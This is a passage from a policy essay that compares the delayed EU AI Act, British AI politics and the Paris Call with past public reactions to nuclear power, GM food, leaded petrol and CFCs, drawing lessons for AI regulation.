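| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit checks and policing | December 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
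| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, denied that the EU was backing down. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions media reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied for looser rules.

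Both explanations could be true. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich told The Decoder in *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* that companies could hardly have met the original deadline, so some delay was probably coming anyway. But late standards do not explain why the package also reduced paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, or why one of its stated goals was to make Europe more competitive. Some critics think it did too little for business. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only given itself more time.

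Nothing suggests that Europeans had become less afraid of AI, so the delay does not fit the idea that governments relax rules when people stop worrying. Most of the postponed duties concern familiar harms, such as an unfair decision about a job or a loan. The duties most relevant to catastrophic risk, which apply to the largest general-purpose models, stayed in place. National Law Review reports that the Omnibus also gave the European AI Office stronger powers, including inspections and penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover while a breach continues.

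### Britain's missing bill

Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories of its declaration, including the United States, China and the EU, recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration did not bind any AI company, but it led to more cooperation between governments, such as an agreement between the British and Canadian safety institutes described in the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*.

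In July 2024 the UK's new Labour government said it would seek to "place requirements" on developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that people expected a draft bill by the end of that year and a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared by spring 2026. The government's plans for the next session of Parliament, announced in May, included no AI bill, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). They did include powers to let businesses test new products, including AI, under controlled conditions.

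Andy Burnham became UK prime minister in July 2026, the month the Hugging Face hack became public. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found Burnham's government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary", but said no country could deal with AI's risks alone.

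A week later the government proposed a clause on AI for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. But Miller, in *Cyber security*, finds it too weak, because it would let the government gather information only after an incident involving "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Much will depend on the detailed rules still to come, which the government will discuss with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

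Burnham's position changed sharply in late November. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attributes the change to a letter from the AI Security Institute and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI had enabled. On 30 November he told MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He did not announce an AI bill.

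Many British MPs want an AI safety law. A Commons committee has called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator that could pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee noted that the AI Security Institute can test models only when developers cooperate. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get far without the government's support.

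The UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against a law in early December. In Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he said that Britain could lose access to frontier models, which come mainly from the United States and China, if it forced companies to accept independent tests. He argued that having rules but "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having the companies and no rules.

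There is some evidence for his worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. But Britain had no AI law. If Britain shows what would happen in the EU without the AI Act, the Act accounts for only about four percentage points, and other European laws could explain some of those. Britain may be an unreliable guide, though, because it is a smaller market and companies might be more willing to skip it. Waiting for a tested model could also be worthwhile if the untested one is dangerous.

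### Rivalry, institutions and influence

Economic rivalry affects all these governments, so it cannot by itself explain why only some have binding rules. It seems to better explain why rules become softer. China relaxed its draft rules, the EU cited competitiveness when it delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems, and American officials cite the race with China to argue against strict laws. Britain, however, depends on foreign models, so its ministers worry more about losing a supplier than about falling behind other countries.

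Legal institutions explain more of the difference, because they determine what happens when politicians cannot agree. The EU's AI Act had already scheduled when its duties would start, so opponents had to get a new law passed to delay them. Britain gets an AI law only if Parliament passes one, and the government largely controls which bills reach a vote. Chinese regulators can issue binding measures without winning an election or a parliamentary vote. The same amount of public worry could therefore lead to a law in one system and a committee report in another.

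The effect of lobbying is harder to measure. Companies had asked for the EU delay, but legislators had an independent reason to agree to it because the standards were late. In Britain, companies may not need to lobby much if ministers already expect them to withhold their models.

Burnham's change of mind is some evidence that expert advice and incidents can influence a leader without a shift in public opinion. The British had been wary of AI for years, and according to The Week the issue seemed peripheral to him when he took office. Public worry may still have made it safe for him to speak strongly, but it has not yet made him accept the risk that Reynolds sees in passing a law.

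### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists three commitments: a shared approach to evaluating advanced models, accountability for everyone involved in AI, and better sharing of information and early warnings.

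The French presidency said that developers would disclose known risks and prepare ways to interrupt their models, and that evaluations should cover loss of control as well as malicious use. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Burnham and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting, but neither of their countries was among the first signatories. Takaichi stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

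At an earlier summit in Paris, in February 2025, 58 countries, including China and India, had endorsed a much vaguer statement in favour of AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025). Britain and the United States did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. The drop from 58 countries to six may mean that governments are more reluctant to make specific promises, even unenforceable ones. But the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the organisers of the Paris Call started with a small remote meeting and left the text open to new signatories.

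Signing was also easier for some governments than for others. France, Finland and the Netherlands already apply the AI Act, which carries fines for violations. The American government did not sign, although several American companies did. Google and Meta did not sign either, but both had signed Trump's voluntary accord six weeks earlier, so they do not object to all voluntary promises. They may have preferred to make them to their own government, which is also best placed to turn them into law.

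## Nuclear power and genetically modified food

Countries also reacted differently to earlier technologies that worried the public. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the late 1970s, while France kept building them. Twenty years later, American farmers planted genetically modified (GM) crops on a vast scale, while France helped keep new ones out of Europe. Governments had promoted both technologies as safe, but large parts of the public came to distrust them.

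### Atoms for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries use nuclear material for purposes such as electricity instead of weapons. The next year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), predicted that electricity would become "too cheap to meter". The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and a single congressional committee oversaw most of its work.

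The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly, in which a small group controls both the decisions and how people understand the issue. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney 2011) explains that a monopoly forms when public enthusiasm leads a government to back a technology, then attention fades and officials leave the details to experts and companies. Supporters of nuclear power stressed cheap electricity, jobs, cleaner air and independence from imported oil. As long as people saw safety as a technical matter for specialists, supporters did not have to prove that reactors were harmless.

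From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local residents and some nuclear scientists challenged the Atomic Energy Commission on safety. Some opponents lobbied and voted. Williams's *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* describes others who used non-violent direct action at reactor sites and organised nearby communities.

### How Baumgartner and Jones measured the change

*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for a book published two years later, describes how the two political scientists would trace such changes over several decades. They counted articles about nuclear power in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines, and judged from each title whether the industry would have welcomed the article. They also recorded which congressional committees held hearings on the subject and whether the hearings were critical. They added "reality checks",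 data on the underlying problem, to see whether attention rose because the problem had become worse.

By the 1970s, negative articles about nuclear power outnumbered positive ones, and more congressional committees were holding hearings on it, with an increasingly critical tone. Opponents who could not persuade the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found other institutions more receptive. A 1969 environmental law let them sue, and the courts applied it to licences that the AEC had already granted. State and local governments used planning laws to delay plants.

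Baumgartner and Jones conclude that nuclear power's public image and the institutions involved in it changed each other. A worse image gave new committees and courts a reason to get involved, and their involvement produced more bad news. According to Cairney, the process began when experts disagreed, before press coverage turned critical. This order makes it unlikely that journalists invented the dispute, but real safety problems could still have been a common cause, worrying experts, journalists and committees alike.

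Titles in a magazine index are a crude measure, but researchers can apply it the same way to every decade. The titles reflect what magazines published, not what the public believed. In 1971, as critical coverage was growing, 58% of Americans were still willing to have a nuclear plant in their community (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

*Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, a survey from the early 1980s, found that most regulators, congressional leaders, outside experts and financiers still supported nuclear energy, even though hearings had multiplied and become more critical. Opponents had nonetheless made decisions slower and more public.

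The theory works less well in some other countries. *Nuclear Energy* (2006) found that it explained part of the industry's rise and fall in Britain but had weaknesses. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* calls it useful but incomplete, since countries often reacted very differently to the same shock because of their history and culture.

### Competing frames

Gamson and Modigliani's *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989) examined television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 onwards. Until the late 1960s, they framed nuclear power as progress, with almost no competing frames. Supporters later also presented it as a route to energy independence. Critics variously described it as a "runaway" technology that nobody could control, an industry that hid its dangers and lacked public accountability, a devil's bargain whose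 harms would come later, and a bad investment.

A frame can affect how much attention an accident gets. In October 1966, fuel partly melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and the press paid little attention. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, journalists already had the runaway and accountability frames. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* cites a *Time* cover that showed the plant under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare".

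Gamson and Modigliani treated media coverage and public opinion as parallel systems, because people also draw on their own experience and conversations when they interpret the news. They did not claim that the coverage caused the change in public opinion.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why some risks frighten people more than others. His paper *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts on risk ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings were close to estimates of how many people each hazard killed in a year, but the other groups also took other factors into account.

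Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether those exposed could control them. Many of these ratings were correlated, so the researchers could summarise them with two factors. The first, dread, combines lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to cause harm. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

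Slovic also argued that people treat an accident as a signal of future risk. A train crash may kill many people, but the public already knows roughly how trains fail. A small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that its operators do not understand it and that worse accidents may follow. This inference can be sensible even if few people have died so far.

Slovic's results are averages, which can hide disagreement. Another psychologist, Lennart Sjöberg, objected that such qualities explain only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation between individuals' risk ratings. They help explain why people in general fear reactors more than cars, but are less useful for explaining why one neighbour fears a reactor and another does not.

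### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* reports that inquiries partly supported both sides. The staff were badly trained and supervised, as critics had said, but the safety systems limited the damage to the plant itself. Most studies have found no detectable health effects on people nearby.

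A spokesman for the plant's owner said at first that there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay from 2022. Soon afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over safety regulation from the AEC, said that a meltdown was possible. Many residents who left the area gave the conflicting information as their reason. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a company that covers up a near-meltdown, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. In the first week, the accident took up 40% of evening television news.

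National opinion changed quickly after the accident. According to the essay, Americans' support for new plants fell from about 60% to about 45%, while opposition rose from about 30% to the same level. The Wilson Quarterly cites a different poll, in which supporters led by 53% to 29% just before the accident and opponents then became a majority for the first time. Support recovered briefly within months, then fell again, partly because an official report brought a second wave of coverage.

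The amount of physical harm does not explain the reaction. Earlier American reactor accidents had killed people but attracted much less attention. After the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, the strength of public reaction in each European country was unrelated to how much the radiation had affected that country, according to the same essay.

The reassurances probably made the distrust worse, although many Americans had doubted the industry before the accident. *Nuclear Power*, a commentary written soon afterwards, complained that government and industry had always told people that the backup systems could not fail. The reputation of the regulator, the NRC, suffered too. The historian J. Samuel Walker, who joined the NRC that June, recalls in *Three Mile Island* that people in his home town nearby did not think highly of the agency. The industry responded with a public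 relations campaign, and Feeney's *Nuclear snow job* criticised utilities for passing the cost on to customers.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, whose report led to a reorganisation of the NRC. The 2022 essay argues that this did little to prevent meltdowns, because the agency often failed to inspect plants and lacked the expertise to know what to change. It argues that the industry's self-policing worked better. Companies had a strong reason to police themselves, since another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

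### Orders fell before the accident

American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They ordered about 40 in 1973 but only two in 1978, and they had already cancelled dozens. In all they cancelled 134 reactors, which made up more than half of the capacity they had ordered, after spending over $15 billion on them.

One cause was slower growth in demand. Before the 1973 oil crisis, Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. Growth then fell to roughly 3% a year, which stretched the doubling time to 23 years, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had planned. They also cancelled coal plants, which few people feared.

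Construction costs were rising as well. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* reports that several of the first commercial reactors had gone far over budget, and that utilities had built them with borrowed money. The borrowing made delays expensive. A utility that borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest and repaid nothing until its plant opened would owe about $1.8 billion if construction took six years and $3.1 billion if it took twelve.

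General public opinion is a poor explanation for the collapse in reactor orders, because most Americans still supported new plants while it happened. But organised opponents may have contributed by raising costs. Each hearing or lawsuit could add months of interest payments, and regulators kept adding safety requirements, some of which meant rebuilding finished work. Cost and distrust are therefore not fully separate explanations, since a utility that cancelled a reactor because of cost may have been responding partly to legal challenges from local residents.

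France had a similar level of public support for nuclear power and cancelled only two reactors. Nuclear plants came to supply more than 75% of its electricity, compared with no more than about 20% in the United States. The French antinuclear movement had no strong party as an ally, and a state-owned utility built standard designs that courts and local governments had few chances to stop. France also had little coal or oil of its own, so institutions were not the only difference.

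California shows how opponents of nuclear power could get around the federal government's exclusive power to regulate radiation safety. In 1976 the state banned new reactors until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because it accepted that California's reasons were economic.

The slowdown may not have made Americans safer. Coal plants supplied much of the electricity that the cancelled reactors would have produced, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

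### Two systems for modified food

Genetic modification lets breeders insert a gene from another species, for example to make maize resist insects. In 1992 the FDA, which regulates most American food, decided to judge food from such crops by its characteristics rather than by how breeders had made it. The European Union had taken the opposite approach in 1990, requiring special approval for a crop because it was genetically modified.

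| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for special treatment | The food differs in a relevant way, such as a new allergen | Breeders used genetic modification |
| Before sale | Companies usually consult the FDA voluntarily | Companies need authorisation |
| Food labels | Mandatory nationwide since 2022 | Mandatory for some foods since 1997 and most since 2004 |
| If politicians cannot agree | The food stays on sale | The food stays off the market |

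In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals of genetically modified (GM) crops until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products. They could do this without passing a ban. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, a pause known as the de facto moratorium. The EU lifted it after new labelling and tracing rules took effect, while the United States, Canada and Argentina were challenging the moratorium at the World Trade Organization.

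Many Americans also doubted that GM food was safe. In a 2014 Pew survey, 37% of adults said it was generally safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists. By then, GM varieties covered about 90% of American maize and soybean acreage. Public doubts had little effect because the food was already on sale, mostly without labels, and opponents would have needed a new law to remove it.

### Why Europe resisted

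Many accounts of public opposition to GM food in Europe begin with BSE, or "mad cow disease". British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government admitted that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. The first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, soon after officials had lost much of their credibility on food safety.

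BSE cannot be the whole explanation. Britain had by far the most cases but did not join the five countries that announced they would block approvals. Austria had found no cases by 1997, when about 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against GM food and crops. The crisis probably made an existing dispute worse and gave people a reason to doubt regulators even where the disease was rare.

Labelling also mattered, because it determines whether people feel they have a choice. From early 1996, two British supermarket chains sold a tomato purée clearly labelled as GM, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well at first. The American GM soybeans came mixed with conventional ones, so shoppers could not avoid them. But the chains withdrew even the labelled purée in 1999, after the wider controversy had grown.

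Companies often fear that consumers will see a label as a warning. Vermont began requiring labels on GM food in 2016. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to GM food there then fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. Vermont differs from other states in many ways, but the result was the opposite of what companies had predicted. Within weeks of the Vermont law taking effect, Congress replaced it with a weaker national standard that let companies put the information behind a scannable code.

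Farmers' interests pushed the United States and Europe further apart, and governments were strictest where strict rules cost their own farmers least. American farmers grew huge areas of soybeans and maize, and the first GM seeds saved them work and money on these crops. European farmers grew few soybeans, and keeping GM crops out protected some of them from imports. But European livestock farmers wanted cheap feed, and the EU kept importing approved GM soybeans for them and never required labels on meat and milk from animals that ate the soybeans.

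### The evidence on food safety

In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed more than 900 publications and found no solid evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared disease patterns in the United States and Canada with those in western Europe, where people eat much less GM food, and found no differences that GM food would explain. The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion in 2010, after 130 EU-funded research projects over 25 years.

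These findings cover foods people have tested and eaten, and do not show that every possible modification is safe. In the 1990s a company developed a soybean with a gene from the Brazil nut, found that the soybean could trigger nut allergies, and abandoned it. The National Academies also reported that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. Someone could accept that GM food is safe to eat and still object to how farmers grow it or to who owns the seeds.

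### Europe's decision on gene-edited crops

Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU's rules on genetically modified (GM) organisms covered plants bred this way. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a law relaxing those rules, without amending the text national governments had agreed, according to the Council of the European Union's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to the EU's GM rules in three decades.

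The EU will treat plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced (category 1) much like conventional plants. Plants with more complex changes (category 2) will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and full labelling. The law took effect on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission (2026).

Much of the law seems to address complaints from the 1990s. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), plants that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides cannot enter category 1, organic farmers may use neither category, and governments may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants. Sellers must label category 1 seeds so that farmers can choose. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on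 Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no comparable route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

Farm groups now largely supported the EU's law on new genomic techniques (NGTs). ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reported that a coalition of 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed it. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, argued that it would help competitiveness and food security, according to WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026). In February, Ingredients Network's *EU pushes ahead on ‘more innovative plant breeding’* (2026) noted that consumer groups still had concerns.

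Public fear may also have faded. In a 2010 EU survey, 66% of Europeans said GM organisms in food worried them, while in 2019 only 27% picked GM ingredients from a list of food concerns. The questions were different, so the real fall was probably smaller. Even so, eight years passed between the court ruling and the new law, which suggests that rules written in a period of distrust can remain long after the distrust fades.

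### Lessons and limits for AI

The reassurances about reactors and beef suggest that politicians take a risk when they tell people that AI companies can regulate themselves. If a serious accident follows, people may stop believing even accurate statements. Unlike the nuclear industry, AI companies have several leaders who have warned about catastrophe themselves. They would have less to retract about the general danger, but could still lose trust over claims that their own precautions work. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of research on attitudes to nuclear energy, recommends better messages but also emphasizes openness, consultation and finishing projects on time and on budget.

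The other clear parallel is institutional. Opponents can contest an American data centre's permits, as they can a reactor's. But a company can release an AI model unless a law prevents it, as with GM food in the United States. Public distrust may therefore block data centres more easily than it makes models safer. California's reactor ban also suggests that states might still be able to restrict data centres on economic grounds even if a federal law barred them from regulating AI models.

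Widespread use of AI weakens the comparison. Few people dealt directly with a reactor, and European shoppers could replace GM food with nearly identical food at little cost. About half of Americans already use chatbots, and many would lose something they value if the chatbots disappeared. A boycott would also do little about AI that employers and governments choose for people.

AI accidents are often harder to see than nuclear ones. At Three Mile Island, television could film the cooling towers and frightened families leaving their homes, and the crisis lasted for days. The Hugging Face hack happened inside computers, so there was nothing comparable to film. Distrust of GM food grew without any accident caused by the technology itself, partly because people had lost faith in food regulators over something else. Anger at social media companies could similarly lead people to distrust AI.

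AI may differ most from nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food in its speed. An American reactor took about a decade to plan and build, so opponents who lost one hearing could try again before it opened. A company can train and release a new AI model within months. The EU took more than five years to replace its GM moratorium with new rules, and the disputed crops mostly stayed out of its fields and shops in the meantime. During a similar delay in making AI rules, existing models would remain in use and companies would release many more.

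## Leaded petrol, ozone-destroying chemicals and recombinant DNA

Public distrust held back nuclear power and genetically modified food, but it barely slowed the use of leaded petrol, which Americans burned for half a century after scientists first warned about it. Governments acted much sooner on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, before most of the harm was visible. Scientists who used recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms, became alarmed about it before the public did, but the epidemics they feared did not happen.

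### The deaths of 1924

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking (burning fuel unevenly), which allowed manufacturers to build more powerful cars. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), Midgley expected the additive to earn about $36 million a year. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and GM sold the fuel under the name "Ethyl", which did not mention lead.

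In 1922, several scientists wrote to warn the government or the company. When the surgeon general asked GM's partner DuPont whether anyone had considered the effects on public health, Midgley replied that they had, but had no experimental data. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), used government archives to trace how the terms changed. At first GM asked only that the bureau keep its progress out of the newspapers. By June 1924 the company could comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, asked for and got the right to approve them. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case a journalist saw one.

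In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the lead additive for petrol died, and 35 others fell seriously ill, many with hallucinations. Kovarik puts the deaths there at seven and counts at least 12 more at DuPont and GM plants. Newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and several cities and states banned leaded petrol. New York City's ban lasted more than three years.

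The companies blamed careless workers. Midgley washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its tests had found little danger to the public. Critics pointed out that the researchers had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up, as it would in a street.

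### Who had to prove what

In May 1925 the surgeon general brought companies, unions and scientists together in Washington. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought nobody should introduce such a substance for general use until it was proved harmless. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

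Most public health officials at the conference disagreed with Henderson. They thought it unfair to ban a useful product without strong evidence that it hurt people. But the alarm led the Ethyl Corporation to stop selling leaded petrol while a committee of university experts investigated.

The committee examined 252 men, including 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, and found no obvious cases of poisoning among them. This was weak evidence of safety. Even if the fuel had visibly poisoned 1% of such workers, a group of 134 would have had about a 26% chance (0.99¹³⁴) of containing no cases. The study also included no children, and the committee's seven months were too short to detect harm that took decades to appear.

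The committee understood some of these limits. In January 1926 it reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at present, but it warned that wider use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to fund further research. Congress did not fund the research, and sales resumed.

The Ethyl Corporation's medical director, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead for the next four decades. He found lead in everyone he tested and concluded that it was a natural part of the body, harmless in adults below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. According to Kovarik, the industry's strategy was to attack every unwelcome study as imperfect and insist that its critics prove harm.

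Critics could hardly do so, because the industry paid for most of the research and exhaust fumes had left almost nobody unexposed for comparison. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that scientists could not identify the effects of low levels of lead until companies had begun removing lead from petrol, because nearly all American children had more than 10 micrograms per decilitre of blood.

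The industry also said that there was no alternative to lead. Kovarik found that this was false and that GM knew it. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, and about two dozen other countries used alcohol blends. Some alternatives had drawbacks (benzene causes cancer), but officials who believed that no alternatives existed had a much stronger reason to accept the risk of lead.

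### How the lead came out

The geochemist Clair Patterson was trying to date the Earth from traces of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, his equipment and his hair kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. If so, Kehoe had mistaken a common level for a natural one. Patterson lost research funding over his stand, but polar ice and seabed sediments later confirmed his results.

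The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren, because lead stays in teeth much longer than in blood. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for social background. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but official inquiries cleared him.

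The first federal limit on lead in petrol rested on recent evidence that children were taking in lead from dust and dirt near roads, rather than on the work of Patterson and Needleman, the heroes of many accounts. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the limit for the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), avoided relying on Patterson because the industry had attacked him so hard that a court might have rejected the rule. Needleman's main findings came later.

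The agency could act because Congress had passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, under strong public pressure to clean up the air and water. Most of that pressure was not about lead. But the Act also required large cuts in other exhaust pollutants, which carmakers planned to achieve with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so GM, which had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol.

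The EPA issued its health-based limit in late 1973, during an oil shortage and over the opposition of several other federal departments. The Ethyl Corporation sued, arguing that the agency needed proof of actual harm. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled that a "significant risk" was enough, because a law against endangering people is meant to prevent injury. The ruling lowered the standard of proof, but companies still did not have to prove their products safe, as Henderson had wanted them to.

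The average blood lead level in young American children then fell quickly, from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, according to Kovarik. Limits on lead in paint and food cans contributed, but the decline closely followed sales of leaded petrol. Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026), in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, found about 100 times less lead in recent hair from Utah than in hair from before 1970, although nearby smelters had also closed. The industry had warned that the limit could close up to 50 refineries; one small, old refinery closed, purportedly because of the rules.

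The limit came too late for most people. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimate in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* that lead lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, and of those born in 1966–70 by an average of 5.9. They inferred children's exposure before 1976 from petrol sales because nobody had tested a national sample.

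### A theory about the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of chemicals for refrigerators. In 1930 he inhaled one in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right, and CFCs were much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids.

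In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom (Cl), which takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃). A loose oxygen atom then sets the chlorine free:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

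ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is unchanged at the end, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland warned that losing 10% of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans. *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, written about a year later, reports that measurements had confirmed most steps in the theory, but not that CFCs broke up in the stratosphere. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone caused by CFCs. Manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements that questioned the science.

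Shoppers could easily buy a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray instead, and sales of CFC aerosols fell sharply before the science was settled or the government acted. In 1977 Congress added wording to the Clean Air Act that pushed regulators to act on ozone despite scientific uncertainty. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, credits much of that wording to one committee staff member, Radford Byerly. The government banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978.

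Public attention then faded, and new calculations in the early 1980s predicted smaller losses of ozone. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, so world production was soon rising again. In May 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their research station had fallen by about a third, an "ozone hole" that the theory had not predicted.

In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists did not yet have conclusive evidence that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and few people had suffered any harm that doctors could trace to ozone loss. Governments later strengthened the treaty to phase out CFCs.

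### Fear, substitutes and DuPont

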